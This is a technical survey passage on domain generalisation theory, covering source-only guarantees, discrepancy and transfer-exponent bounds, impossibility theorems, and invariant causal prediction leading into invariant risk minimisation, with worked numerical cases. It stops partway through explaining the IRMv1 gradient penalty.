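# Invariant risk minimisation and domain generalisation: when does source-only training guarantee low target risk?

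## What are source-only training and a guarantee on the target?

Domain generalisation means training a classifier on data from one or more distributions so that it works on a different distribution that supplied no training data. Classical learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but often they don't. A diagnostic tool built at one hospital and used at another will be applied to patients with different diets and genes, and to lab results produced with different batches of chemicals. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) discusses this as the "Harvard-Stanford problem": a predictor trained on Harvard's patients can make more errors at Stanford than Stanford's own predictor does, and vice versa. This hardly matters for Harvard and Stanford, since each can use its own predictor, but a rural clinic with too few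 records to train one needs a tool that works on its patients even though none of them appear in the training data.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is one of many proposed methods for building such tools. It looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same in every training distribution. Whether any method can succeed depends on how the training distributions relate to the new one and on which predictors the learner (the training algorithm) can choose from.

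### Distributions, risk and support

Write x for an input, such as a patient's lab results, and y for its label, ill or healthy. A distribution over labelled examples has two parts: how often each input occurs, and how likely each label is given the input. The learner trains on independent draws from a source distribution S. What counts in the end is performance on the target distribution T. A *domain* is any one distribution of labelled examples, so each hospital is a domain. (Papers on IRM say "environment".)

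The *risk* of a classifier h on a distribution D is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example:

R(h, D) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Even the best classifier may have positive risk. If 30% of patients with the same test results are ill, the best prediction for them is "healthy", which will be wrong 30% of the time. The classifier that always picks the most likely label is the *Bayes classifier*. Its risk on D, written R*(D), is the *Bayes risk*, the lowest that any classifier can reach on D. The *excess risk* of h is R(h, D) − R*(D), the part of its risk that a better classifier could remove.

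The *support* of a distribution is the region where its probability mass lies. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. Practically none of the examples the learner collects from S will fall outside the support of S, however many it collects.

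### Hypothesis classes and feature maps

A *hypothesis class* H is the set of classifiers that the learner may return. One example is the class of threshold rules on a line. For each number t, it contains the rule that labels x as 1 if x ≥ t and as 0 otherwise. The *VC dimension* of a class measures its richness as the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. The threshold class has VC dimension 1 because it can give a single point either label, but given two points, no threshold labels the left one 1 and the right one 0.

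*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the default way of choosing from H, selects the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data. With several source domains, ERM pools their examples and ignores which domain each came from. If H has finite VC dimension d, then on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to bring ERM's risk within ε of the lowest in H, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound applies to risk on the distribution that produced the examples.

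Many predictors work in two steps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write a predictor as f = w∘φ, where φ turns the input into features and w classifies them. In a neural network, φ is typically everything before the last layer. We call φ a *feature map* and write Φ for the class of candidate maps. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, give two examples of Φ for inputs with D coordinates: all ways of selecting K of the coordinates, and all linear maps to K dimensions with matrix entries between −1 and 1.

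For the second step, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use *k-nearest-neighbour classification*, which gives a new point the majority label among the k training examples closest to it. If k grows with the number of examples n, but more slowly than n (for example, k = √n), then under mild conditions the risk approaches the Bayes risk on the distribution that supplied the examples. Here, closeness is the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) in feature space, so φ determines which training examples count as neighbours. The method also labels points far from all the training data, but the convergence result doesn't cover them.

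### Three cases

Three small problems, modelled on drawings by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, illustrate the definitions. Each input is a pair (x1, x2). The two classes are equally likely, and the inputs of each class are uniformly distributed over the region given in the table. Φ contains only two maps, "keep x1" and "keep x2".

| Case | Source, class 0 | Source, class 1 | Target, class 0 | Target, class 1 |
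|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 in [0,1], x2 in [0,1] | x1 in [0,1], x2 in [3,4] | x1 in [8,9], x2 in [0,1] | x1 in [8,9], x2 in [3,4] |
| B | x1 in [0,1], x2 in [0,1] | x1 in [3,4], x2 in [3,4] | x1 in [8,9], x2 in [0,1] | x1 in [8,9], x2 in [3,4] |
| C | x1 in [0,1], x2 in [0,1] | x1 in [3,4], x2 in [3,4] | x1 in [3,4], x2 in [0,1] | x1 in [0,1], x2 in [3,4] |

For example, x2 could be a blood marker that the illness raises, and x1 a reading that depends on which machine the lab used. In Case A, the source hospital ran everyone's sample on one machine, and the target clinic runs everyone's on another. In Case B, the source hospital happened to use one machine for its healthy patients and a second for its ill ones, while the target clinic uses a third for everyone. In Case C, the source hospital is the same as in Case B, but the target clinic uses the first machine for its ill patients and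 the second for its healthy ones.

The regions of the two classes never overlap, so the Bayes risk is zero on every source and every target in the table. The map "keep x2" with the rule "class 1 if x2 > 2" makes no errors on the source or the target in any of the three cases. The map also brings the two populations together. In Case A, a target patient at (8.5, 0.4) is 8.3 units away from a source patient at (0.2, 0.4), and after dropping x1 the distance between them is zero. So Φ contains a good map in every case, but this doesn't establish whether a learner could tell from its data which of the two maps it is.

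### How a target can differ from a source

The literature sorts differences between S and T by which part of the distribution changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs occur with different frequencies across domains, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A clinic with older patients is an example if a patient of a given age with given results is as likely to be ill there as elsewhere.

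Under *label shift*, also known as prior shift, the proportions of the classes change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that becomes rarer through prevention, while the people who do have it show the same clinical picture as before. Label shift can also arise unintentionally. *Ego4OOD* (2026) presents a benchmark of first-person video in which models are trained on all recording locations except one and tested on the location left out. When that location is "iiith", the test set has a different mix of labels from the training set.

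The third kind is a *change of the labelling rule*, or concept shift, in which the same input has a different label or different probabilities for each label. For example, the same symptoms can indicate one disease in one population and a different disease in another.

According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate shift and label shift are arguably the most popular assumptions, because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, though critics have found either one alone too narrow for common tasks. There is also a difficulty with the definitions themselves. To ask whether the labelling rule has changed at x, one compares the label probabilities of S and T at x. But S fixes those probabilities only where it has mass. As Chen and Xia point out, outside the support of S they can take any value without altering S at all, so the size of the change is arbitrary there. (Their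 own remedy is to pair up nearby source and target points and compare the labels within each pair.)

Cases A, B and C all have this problem because the source and target supports are disjoint in each. We can call all three covariate shift, since the rule "class 1 if x2 > 2" labels both source and target correctly. But the source distribution doesn't imply that description, and a learner that sees only the source can't check it.

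### What data the learner has

Settings differ in the number of source domains and in what the learner sees of the target. With a single source, as in the three cases, the data are n labelled examples from S. With several sources, the learner usually also knows which domain each example came from and can compare the domains. Dwork and colleagues explain that similarities between populations help to isolate mechanisms that carry over to new ones, while differences can indicate features that hold only locally.

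As for the target, there are three settings.

- **Source only.** The learner has labelled source data and nothing from the target, not even inputs without labels. This is *source-only training*. Domain generalisation is the usual name when there are several sources.
- **Source plus unlabelled target data.** The clinic sends its patients' lab results without diagnoses. The literature calls this unsupervised domain adaptation.
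- **Source plus some labelled target data.** The clinic has also diagnosed a few of its patients. The aim is to get by with few, since with plenty one could train on the target directly and forget the source. By the formula for ERM above, that would take some thousands of diagnosed patients for a class of VC dimension 10 and ε = 0.05, leaving constants aside.

Source-only training rules out using target data even to choose settings such as the learning rate. If someone picks the settings that give the best accuracy on target examples, target data have become part of the training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection, and they ask researchers to disclose it and to limit how often an algorithm may access target data.

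### The form of a guarantee

High accuracy on one target, measured after the fact, is evidence about that target. A *guarantee* is a theorem: it covers every pair of source and target that meets its assumptions, and it holds before anyone has looked at the target. The source-only guarantee of Bhattacharjee and colleagues has a typical form. Under their assumptions (chiefly the Statistical IRM assumption, that Φ contains at least one map suited to both source and target, and the further condition that every map in Φ that works well on the source is suited to both) there is a learning rule L such that for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there exists a number N with the following property. If the learner draws n ≥ N source examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

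R(L(sample), T) ≤ R*(T) + ε.

The ε bounds the excess risk on the target. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of the training sample, such as a run of very unusual patients, but not for an unlucky choice of target. A small excess risk means a low risk only if R*(T) is low, as it is in Cases A to C. Some guarantees use a benchmark other than the Bayes risk. Dwork and colleagues compare the learner with the worst hypothesis that the source data do not rule out, so their guarantee still holds when the sources are uninformative, but it then permits a large target error.

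The strength of a guarantee depends on what the sample size N may depend on. *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency* (2022) expresses this difference in its notation. In the standard model of learning, N is a function of the accuracy, the confidence and the class, so the same N works for every distribution P. In the weaker model, N may also depend on P.

Guaranteeing zero risk can take far more examples than guaranteeing low risk, even when source and target are the same distribution. Suppose that H contains 1,000 classifiers, one of which makes no errors, and that the learner returns any classifier that fits all n training examples. A classifier with a risk of 10% or more fits all n examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. The probability that at least one such classifier does so is at most 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 94. So 94 examples are enough for a risk under 10% with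 at least 95% probability, whatever the distribution. For a risk of exactly zero, the number of examples depends on the smallest non-zero risk in the class. If that is 10%, 94 examples are still enough, but if it is 0.1%, the same bound requires about 9,900. Since the smallest non-zero risk depends on the unknown distribution, we can't tell how many examples are enough.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to show that for any finite class the expected error falls exponentially in n, at a speed that depends on the distribution. At the other extreme, it cites the class of all measurable classifiers. For that class, there is a learner whose error tends to zero for every distribution on which a perfect classifier exists, but this guarantee is weaker because the convergence can be arbitrarily slow and no rate holds for all of these distributions.

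The source-only guarantee above is the weaker kind. Its N may depend on both S and T, and the learner has no data from T for estimating N.

Changing the order of the conditions can also decide whether a guarantee exists. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, start from models that fit five-digit addition perfectly and then fail on six digits. In their setting, the learner sees the correct labels for a growing set of inputs, such as all strings up to some length, and has to recover the rule for every input. If the amount it must see may depend on both the rule and the order in which inputs appear, a finite amount is enough exactly when the hypothesis class, the set of possible rules, is countable. If one amount must work for every rule in the class, with the order fixed, the class has to be finite. If that amount must also work for every order, no class with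 more than two rules can meet the requirement unless the set of inputs is finite. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee depends on both the hypothesis class and the train/test split. A bound proved for longer strings therefore doesn't carry over to test inputs that differ in some other way.

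## Why can labelled source data alone not settle the target risk?

Suppose a guarantee's assumptions allow the same source to be paired with either of two targets that give the same inputs opposite labels. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it can't have low risk on both targets. A short proof based on this argument shows that every guarantee needs an assumption relating the target to the source.

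### Two targets, one source

Let T0 and T1 be two targets with the same distribution of inputs, both compatible with the source S. Suppose for now that each of them gives every input a single correct label. Let B be the set of inputs where these labels differ, and let ε be its probability. On an input in B, any classifier h is wrong for at least one of the two targets. Hence

R(h, T0) + R(h, T1) ≥ ε.

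The learner's output depends on the source sample and possibly on its own random choices, but not on which target comes next. Averaging the inequality over samples and random choices shows that the expected risks on the two targets add up to at least ε, so one of them is at least ε/2.

This argument holds for any source sample size, so more source data can't help. Unlabelled target data can't help either, since T0 and T1 have the same inputs. A similar inequality holds for excess risk when labels are noisy. If there are two classes and, on both targets, the more likely label's probability exceeds the other's by at least Δ throughout B, the two excess risks add up to at least Δε.

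Case C is an example. The rules "class 1 if x1 > 2" and "class 1 if x2 > 2" both fit its source perfectly, but they disagree on every patient at the target clinic, because each patient has one high value and one low one. The x2 rule is right in Case C. Let Case C′ be the same source and the same clinic, but with the x1 rule right, as it would be if x1 were the blood marker and x2 the reading that depends on the machine. Then ε = 1, and every learner has an expected risk of at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. Tossing a coin for each patient gives an expected risk of exactly 1/2 in both, so no learner has a lower worst-case expected risk than random guessing.

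Therefore, no theorem can guarantee a target risk of at most 0.1 with 95% probability in both cases. The expected risk would then be at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 in both. Such a guarantee requires an assumption that excludes C or C′, and the source data cannot show which one to exclude.

Having several source domains doesn't remove the problem. Dwork and colleagues give the extreme example of observed populations that are all identical and an unobserved one that is very different. They also point out that even knowing the source distributions exactly wouldn't be enough. That knowledge would narrow the candidates to the hypotheses that do well on every source, but the learner would still have to pick one.

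### The discrepancy bound

A natural assumption is that the target is close to the source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, measure closeness relative to the hypothesis class H. They prove that every h in H satisfies

R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the source risk. The second is half the *HΔH-divergence*, which compares how often two hypotheses disagree on the source and on the target:

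d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 sup |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|,

where the supremum runs over all pairs h, h′ in H. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R(h, S) + R(h, T) that any single hypothesis in H reaches. The hypothesis h* that reaches it is the *ideal joint hypothesis*. If λ is large, no member of H does well on both distributions.

The proof compares h with h*. If h errs on a target example, then either h* errs on it too or h and h* disagree there, so R(h, T) is at most R(h*, T) plus the probability that h and h* disagree on the target. This probability differs from the probability that they disagree on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH(S, T). On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them errs, which happens with probability at most R(h, S) + R(h*, S). Adding these terms gives the bound.

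The bound is useful when source and target are close. Suppose the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the target inputs are uniform on [0.05, 1.05], and H is the set of threshold rules. Suppose also that the threshold at 0.5 is correct on both distributions, so λ is zero. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and an interval's probability differs by at most 0.05 between the two distributions, so half the divergence is 0.05. A rule with source risk 0.02 therefore has target risk at most 0.07.

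From source data alone, however, a learner can estimate only the first of the three terms. Estimating the divergence requires target inputs, for example to train a classifier to tell them from source inputs. Estimating λ requires target labels.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In Case A, let H contain all threshold rules of the form "class 1 if x1 ≥ t" or "class 1 if x2 ≥ t". Consider the thresholds on x1 at 5 and at 10. All source inputs have x1 between 0 and 1, so both rules label them 0. All target inputs have x1 between 8 and 9, so the rules disagree on every one. Their disagreement rate is 0 on the source and 1 on the target, so half the divergence is |0 − 1| = 1 and the bound on the target risk is at least 1. Yet the threshold at x2 = 2 makes no errors on either distribution.

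In Case A, every rule in H has the same risk on the source as on the target. Thresholds on x1 have risk 1/2 on both, because x1 carries no information about the class in either. Thresholds on x2 also have equal risks, because x2 has the same relation to the class in both. The divergence is large only because it counts disagreements between rules that no sensible learner would return.

Later bounds have refined the middle term. In *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, Wang and Mao prove a bound that replaces this term with √(2D), where D is a discrepancy related to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their bound still contains λ, which they say might be inevitable.

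### Distances that ignore the hypothesis class

Another approach compares the densities of the inputs. Assume covariate shift, and suppose that no region of inputs is more than W times as common on the target as on the source. Then errors can become at most W times as common:

R(h, T) ≤ W · R(h, S).

For example, if patients over 70 make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, and the populations are otherwise alike, then W = 5. A source risk of 0.02 guarantees a target risk of at most 0.1.

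In Case A the target inputs lie where the source has no mass, so W is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a problem of this kind to criticise both density ratios and divergences. Density ratios suggest that generalising from source data is impossible there, and divergences suggest much the same, although source data are enough.

A bound from September 2026 has much the same difficulty. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the gap between a hypothesis's average loss on the training data and its risk on the targets by two terms. The first depends on stability, meaning how much the average loss changes when a fresh sample replaces the data of one source domain. It shrinks with more data and with stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on complex hypotheses). The second is proportional to the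 average Jensen-Shannon distance between the source and target distributions. Source data can't reduce this term, and Zheng writes that nothing can be done about it without access to the target. For disjoint supports and a loss between 0 and 1, it is about 2.35, which exceeds the largest possible loss. The bound therefore addresses small samples but does not solve the two-target problem.

### The impossibility theorems

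The discrepancy bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are together enough. Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could do without one of them, especially under covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that it can't, even if the learner also has unlabelled target data. Their two theorems say that

- covariate shift and a small λ are not enough, and
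- covariate shift and a small HΔH-divergence are not enough.

In both cases, "small" can mean arbitrarily small. One can choose a labelled source and a distribution of target inputs so that, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target meets the two conditions and gives the learner a target risk of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

The proofs use the two-target argument. For the second theorem, let the source inputs be the 500 points 0.001, 0.003, …, 0.999, all equally likely and all with label 0. Let the target inputs be the 500 points 0.002, 0.004, …, 1.000. (This is the paper's construction with our own numbers.) Threshold rules can barely distinguish the two distributions, because any interval contains about as many source points as target points. Half the divergence is only 0.002. Now suppose the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Both labellings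 satisfy covariate shift, since no input occurs in both the source and the target. Whatever the learner returns, its risks on the two targets add up to 1. The bound is still correct, because λ is zero for the first target and 0.998 for the second, but the learner cannot determine which value applies.

The first theorem requires λ to be small for both target labellings, so the construction puts the target in a small part of the source. Suppose the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with label 1 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 0 elsewhere, and the target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1. If the target labels are all 1, predicting 1 above 0.85 and 0 below gives λ = 0.05. If they are all 0, always predicting 0 gives λ = 0.1. A good joint hypothesis exists either way, but the two hypotheses disagree on every target input. Only the all-0 target satisfies covariate shift here, though both targets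 would if source and target points were interleaved between 0.95 and 1, as in the previous example.

The same example shows the danger of *reweighting*, a popular method that gives more weight to source examples resembling the unlabelled target data. Here it puts all the weight on source inputs above 0.95, which have label 0, so the learner predicts 0 on the target. ERM without reweighting picks the threshold at 0.85 and predicts 1. If the true target labels are 0, reweighting lowers the target risk from 1 to 0, but if they are 1, it raises the risk from 0 to 1. The training data cannot be used to distinguish these two cases.

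Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is in a sense irrelevant in this setting, because it can't replace either of the other two assumptions and isn't needed when both hold. Their constructions use source and target distributions with no inputs in common, but they note that giving every missing point a very small weight would not change the phenomenon. The learner would eventually see those points, but may need a great deal of data to do so. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions relating source and target, and with a small hypothesis class that fits the target perfectly, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of these examples can be unlabelled target examples.

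### The transfer exponent

Both kinds of bound above start from a distance between distributions. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, compare the risks directly. Write E_S(h) for the amount by which the source risk of h exceeds the lowest source risk in H, and E_T(h) for the same quantity on the target. (These excesses are relative to the best member of H, which may be worse than the Bayes classifier.) A number ρ > 0 is a *transfer exponent* from S to T if there is a constant C such that every h in H satisfies

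E_T(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_S(h), or equivalently E_T(h) ≤ (C · E_S(h))^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 1 and C = 1, the target excess risk is at most the source excess risk. With ρ = 2 and C = 1, a source excess risk of 0.01 allows a target excess risk of up to 0.1. To guarantee a target excess risk of at most 0.01, the learner needs a source excess risk of at most 0.0001.

An exponent of 2 can arise when the source contains few borderline cases. Let the true label be 1 everywhere on [0, 1], let the target inputs be uniform there, and let the source inputs have density 2x, so that they are rare near 0. A rule that predicts 1 only for inputs of at least t errs on the inputs below t, so its risk is t on the target and t² on the source. At t = 0.1, the target risk is 0.1 and the source risk is 0.01. If source and target are swapped, the same rule has a source risk of 0.1 and a target risk of 0.01, so transfer can be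 much easier in one direction than in the other. The HΔH-divergence does not capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

The definition leads directly to a rate. If H has VC dimension d and the learner runs ERM on n source examples, its target excess is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

(d/n)^(1/((2 − β)ρ)).

Here β, between 0 and 1, describes the label noise on the source. β = 1 if some member of H fits the source perfectly, and setting β = 0 means assuming nothing about the noise. If d = 10, β = 1 and the desired target excess is 0.1, then n is about 100 for ρ = 1, about 1,000 for ρ = 2 and about 100,000 for ρ = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove a lower bound that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case a learner with only source data can't do much better.

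The transfer exponent avoids both problems of Case A because it doesn't require the source and target supports to overlap and isn't affected by disagreements between rules that do badly on the source. In Case A, every axis-aligned threshold has the same risk on source and target, so we can take ρ = 1 and C = 1.

The exponent ρ can also be more informative than the divergence when the supports overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the source is uniform on [0, 2], the target is uniform on [0, 1], and the true threshold is at 1/2. The thresholds at 0 and 1 disagree on half the source and all of the target. Half the divergence is therefore 1/2, and the discrepancy bound never drops below 1/2 however many examples the learner has. But the target risk of a threshold rule is at most twice its source risk, so ρ = 1 with C = 2, and the target risk goes to zero as the source sample grows.

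A source-only learner can't use the transfer exponent to check whether it is in a good situation, because ρ and C depend on the target's labels. Assuming a finite exponent is a strong assumption. The inequality forces E_T(h) = 0 whenever E_S(h) = 0, so no finite exponent exists if even one hypothesis is optimal on the source but not on the target, as in Cases B and C.

### When every good source hypothesis is good on the target

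We can drop the particular form of the inequality and keep what matters. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, define the *weak modulus of transfer*:

δ(ε) = sup { E_T(h) : h in H and E_S(h) ≤ ε }.

δ(ε) is the largest target excess among all hypotheses whose source excess is at most ε. A learner that reaches source excess ε therefore has target excess at most δ(ε). This is true by definition, as the paper says, but the definition is still useful because it identifies the quantity that the discrepancy bound and the transfer exponent both bound from above. Either bound can be loose, as in Case A, where an upper bound on δ(ε) was large even though δ(ε) was small.

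As ε goes to zero, δ(ε) approaches a limit. For a finite class, this is the worst target excess of any hypothesis that is optimal on the source. If the limit is zero, source data suffice because every near-optimal source hypothesis is also near-optimal on the target. If the limit is positive, some hypotheses do as well as possible on the source and still do worse on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe mention an object classifier that relies on background colour, which can be a good predictor in the source and harmful in the target.

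For the axis-aligned thresholds, the four cases compare as follows.

| Case | Half the HΔH-divergence | λ | Worst target risk among rules with zero source risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C′ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The discrepancy bound is the same in every row, but the last column ranges from the best possible value to the worst. In Case A, only thresholds on x2 fit the source, and they all work on the target. In Case B, the threshold at x1 = 2 also fits the source, but it assigns every target patient to class 1 and so misclassifies half of them. In Cases C and C′, one of the two rules that fit the source misclassifies every target patient.

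*Localisation* moves the discrepancy bound closer to this principle by comparing only hypotheses with low source risk. Wang and Mao use it to sharpen their own bound. Applied to the HΔH-divergence, it fixes Case A, because keeping only rules with source risk below 0.4 excludes all thresholds on x1, and the remaining rules disagree with each other equally often on source and target. Localisation doesn't help in Case C, because the x1 rule has zero source risk and is not excluded.

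In Case C, a learner that happens to choose x2 still makes no errors on the target. But the data don't determine that choice, and the same learner is wrong about every patient in Case C′. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a hardness theorem of this kind for learners that choose among feature maps.

We can also build the preference into the hypothesis class by letting H contain only thresholds on x2. In Cases A, B and C, x2 has the same distribution and the same relation to the class on source and target, so the divergence and λ are both zero, and the discrepancy bound reduces to R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S). Every rule in H that is good on the source is then good on the target, without any additional data. This guarantee depends on our assumption that x1 isn't needed. The assumption is false in Case C′, where the divergence is still zero but λ is 1, and a rule that fits the source perfectly has a target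 risk of 1.

So choosing a hypothesis class for source-only training also makes an assumption about the target. In ordinary learning, a larger class mainly requires more examples, which one can collect. Here, a larger class may add hypotheses that fit the source perfectly but fail on the target, and no number of source examples will rule them out. If H contains every classifier, a hypothesis can fit the source perfectly and be wrong about every target input outside the source support. A smaller class excludes some of these hypotheses, but it may also exclude the ones that would have worked on the target.

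## What does invariant risk minimisation assume, and what does it compute?

A learner with several source domains can drop features whose relation to the label differs between domains, instead of fixing the features in advance through a small hypothesis class. ERM can't do this because it pools the domains. IRM is designed to do it, using an idea from a method for finding causes.

### Invariant causal prediction

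Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some subset S* of the inputs has the same relation to the label in every domain. The inputs themselves may have any distribution. In the linear version,

Y = μ + γ · X_S* + noise,

where μ, γ and the distribution of the noise are the same in every domain, and the noise is independent of the inputs in S*.

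The direct causes of the label form such a subset, as long as the label's mechanism stays the same. To show this, Peters and colleagues use a *structural equation model*, which computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. A new domain may change the equations of the inputs, but if it doesn't change the label's equation, the label still depends on its direct causes in the same way.

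For example, suppose a toxin gives a disease to 30% of the people it reaches. A town with more exposure has more disease, but the rate among exposed people is still 30%. Effects of the label are less reliable. Suppose a blood marker is high in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half of all patients are ill, then 90% of those with a high marker are ill. If only a tenth of all patients are ill, this figure falls to 50%. (The marker in Cases A to C avoids this problem because its ranges for ill and healthy patients don't overlap.)

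The learner doesn't know S*, so *invariant causal prediction* (ICP) searches for it. ICP tests whether each subset of the inputs has the same relation to the label in all domains. One version of the test fits a single linear regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across domains. ICP returns the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. If the test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, S* passes, so every input ICP returns belongs to S*.

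Peters and colleagues apply this to yeast, treating 160 normal samples as one domain and strains that each lack one gene as the other. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the altered strains, so the empty subset fails the test. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference between the domains is no longer significant, so the subset containing only YPL273W passes.

With a single domain, ICP returns no inputs, because there is nothing to compare and the empty subset passes. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that ICP also easily returns the empty set when the domains differ in too few ways.

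The search also takes a lot of computation, because each additional input doubles the number of subsets. The yeast data cover 6,170 genes, so Peters and colleagues first picked ten candidate causes for each gene and then tested subsets of at most three. Gu and colleagues prove that, even with two domains and exact knowledge of their covariances, it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. An algorithm that always decides this in polynomial time is therefore unlikely to exist, since it would imply P = NP.

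### The IRM problem

A search over subsets of inputs makes sense only if the inputs are meaningful variables, and image pixels are not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces the subset with a feature map φ. The paper's example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. If 80% of the cows in one domain stand on grass and 90% in another, φ should drop the background and keep the animal's shape.

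Write L_e(f) for the average loss of a predictor f in domain e, for example its mean squared error. (IRM papers call this the risk, but it need not be the probability of misclassifying.) A feature map φ *elicits an invariant predictor* across a set of domains if there is one classifier w that is optimal on top of φ in all of them:

L_e(w∘φ) ≤ L_e(w′∘φ) for every classifier w′ and every domain e in the set.

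If each hospital kept φ and trained the last step on its own unlimited data, they could all end up with the same w.

For squared loss and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, the best w predicts the average label given the features. As Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, φ therefore elicits an invariant predictor exactly when any two domains e and e′ satisfy

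E_e[Y | φ(X) = z] = E_e′[Y | φ(X) = z]

for every feature value z that occurs in both. With labels 0 and 1, this average is the probability of class 1. The condition does not restrict feature values that occur in only one domain. If φ retains something that identifies the hospital, no value occurs in two domains and the condition holds trivially.

Invariance alone doesn't make a predictor useful. A map that sends every input to the same value passes whenever the average label is equal in all domains. IRM therefore looks for the lowest loss among the maps that pass:

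minimise Σ_e L_e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: w minimises L_e(w′∘φ) over all w′, for every training domain e.

This is a two-level problem, because checking the constraint for a single φ means solving another minimisation in every domain.

Unlike many domain adaptation methods, IRM does not require the features to have the same distribution in every domain. That requirement can be harmful. Suppose half the patients in one domain are ill and 90% are ill in another, and a classifier makes no errors in the first. If its features have the same distribution in both domains, it also labels half the patients in the second domain ill, so it misclassifies at least 40% of the patients in that domain.

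### A regression example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the definition with two inputs, one a cause of the label and the other an effect:

- X1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ².
- Y = X1 + Gaussian noise of variance σ².
- X2 = Y + Gaussian noise of variance 1.

The value of σ² changes from domain to domain. "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses 10 and 20 for the training domains, but 1 and 4 make the arithmetic simpler.

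The best linear predictor from both inputs has coefficients 1/(σ² + 1) on X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X2. These are (0.5, 0.5) at σ² = 1 and (0.2, 0.8) at σ² = 4. The predictor puts more weight on X2 as σ² grows because X1 differs from Y by noise of variance σ², while X2 differs from Y by noise of variance 1. The coefficient from regression on X2 alone also varies, from 0.67 at σ² = 1 to 0.89 at σ² = 4. Regression on X1 alone always gives a coefficient of 1, so of the three choices, only keeping X1 alone elicits an invariant predictor.

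ERM on equal amounts of data from both domains gives roughly 0.29·X1 + 0.71·X2. This predictor's mean squared error, averaged over the two domains, is 0.71, compared with 2.5 for X1 alone, so using X2 fits the training data much better. Minimising the loss in the worse domain instead gives 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2, which puts even more weight on X2. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, such worst-case training amounts to minimising some weighted average of the domains' losses.

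The advantage of X1 appears in domains that differ more from the training domains. If X2 is set to 1,000 regardless of Y, the ERM predictor has a mean squared error of about 510,000, while the error of X1 is still σ². Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst loss over all such domains, and X1 is the only linear predictor whose worst loss is finite.

X1 is not the best choice in every domain, though. If σ² is 100 and X2 still follows its original equation, the loss is 100 for X1 and about 8.7 for the ERM predictor. Gu and colleagues make the same point with images of cows and camels. If the background matches the animal in 95% of one domain's images and 70% of another's, an invariant predictor ignores the background. This protects against a domain where the match is reversed, but loses accuracy wherever the background still matches more than half the time.

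The example also shows how IRM differs from ICP. ICP requires the errors of X1 to have the same distribution in both domains, but their variance is 1 in one domain and 4 in the other. With enough data, ICP rejects all four subsets of the inputs and finds no cause. IRM allows the noise to change as long as the best predictor stays the same.

### IRMv1 and its gradient penalty

To avoid the two-level problem, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from optimal in each domain. An obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the domain's own best classifier, can grow as φ approaches the right answer, so gradient descent would move φ away from it. For example, let φ keep X1 and c·X2, and let w put weight 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second. At σ² = 1, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5/c, so the squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25/c². It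 is about 25 at c = 0.1 and about 2,500 at c = 0.01, but zero at c = 0.

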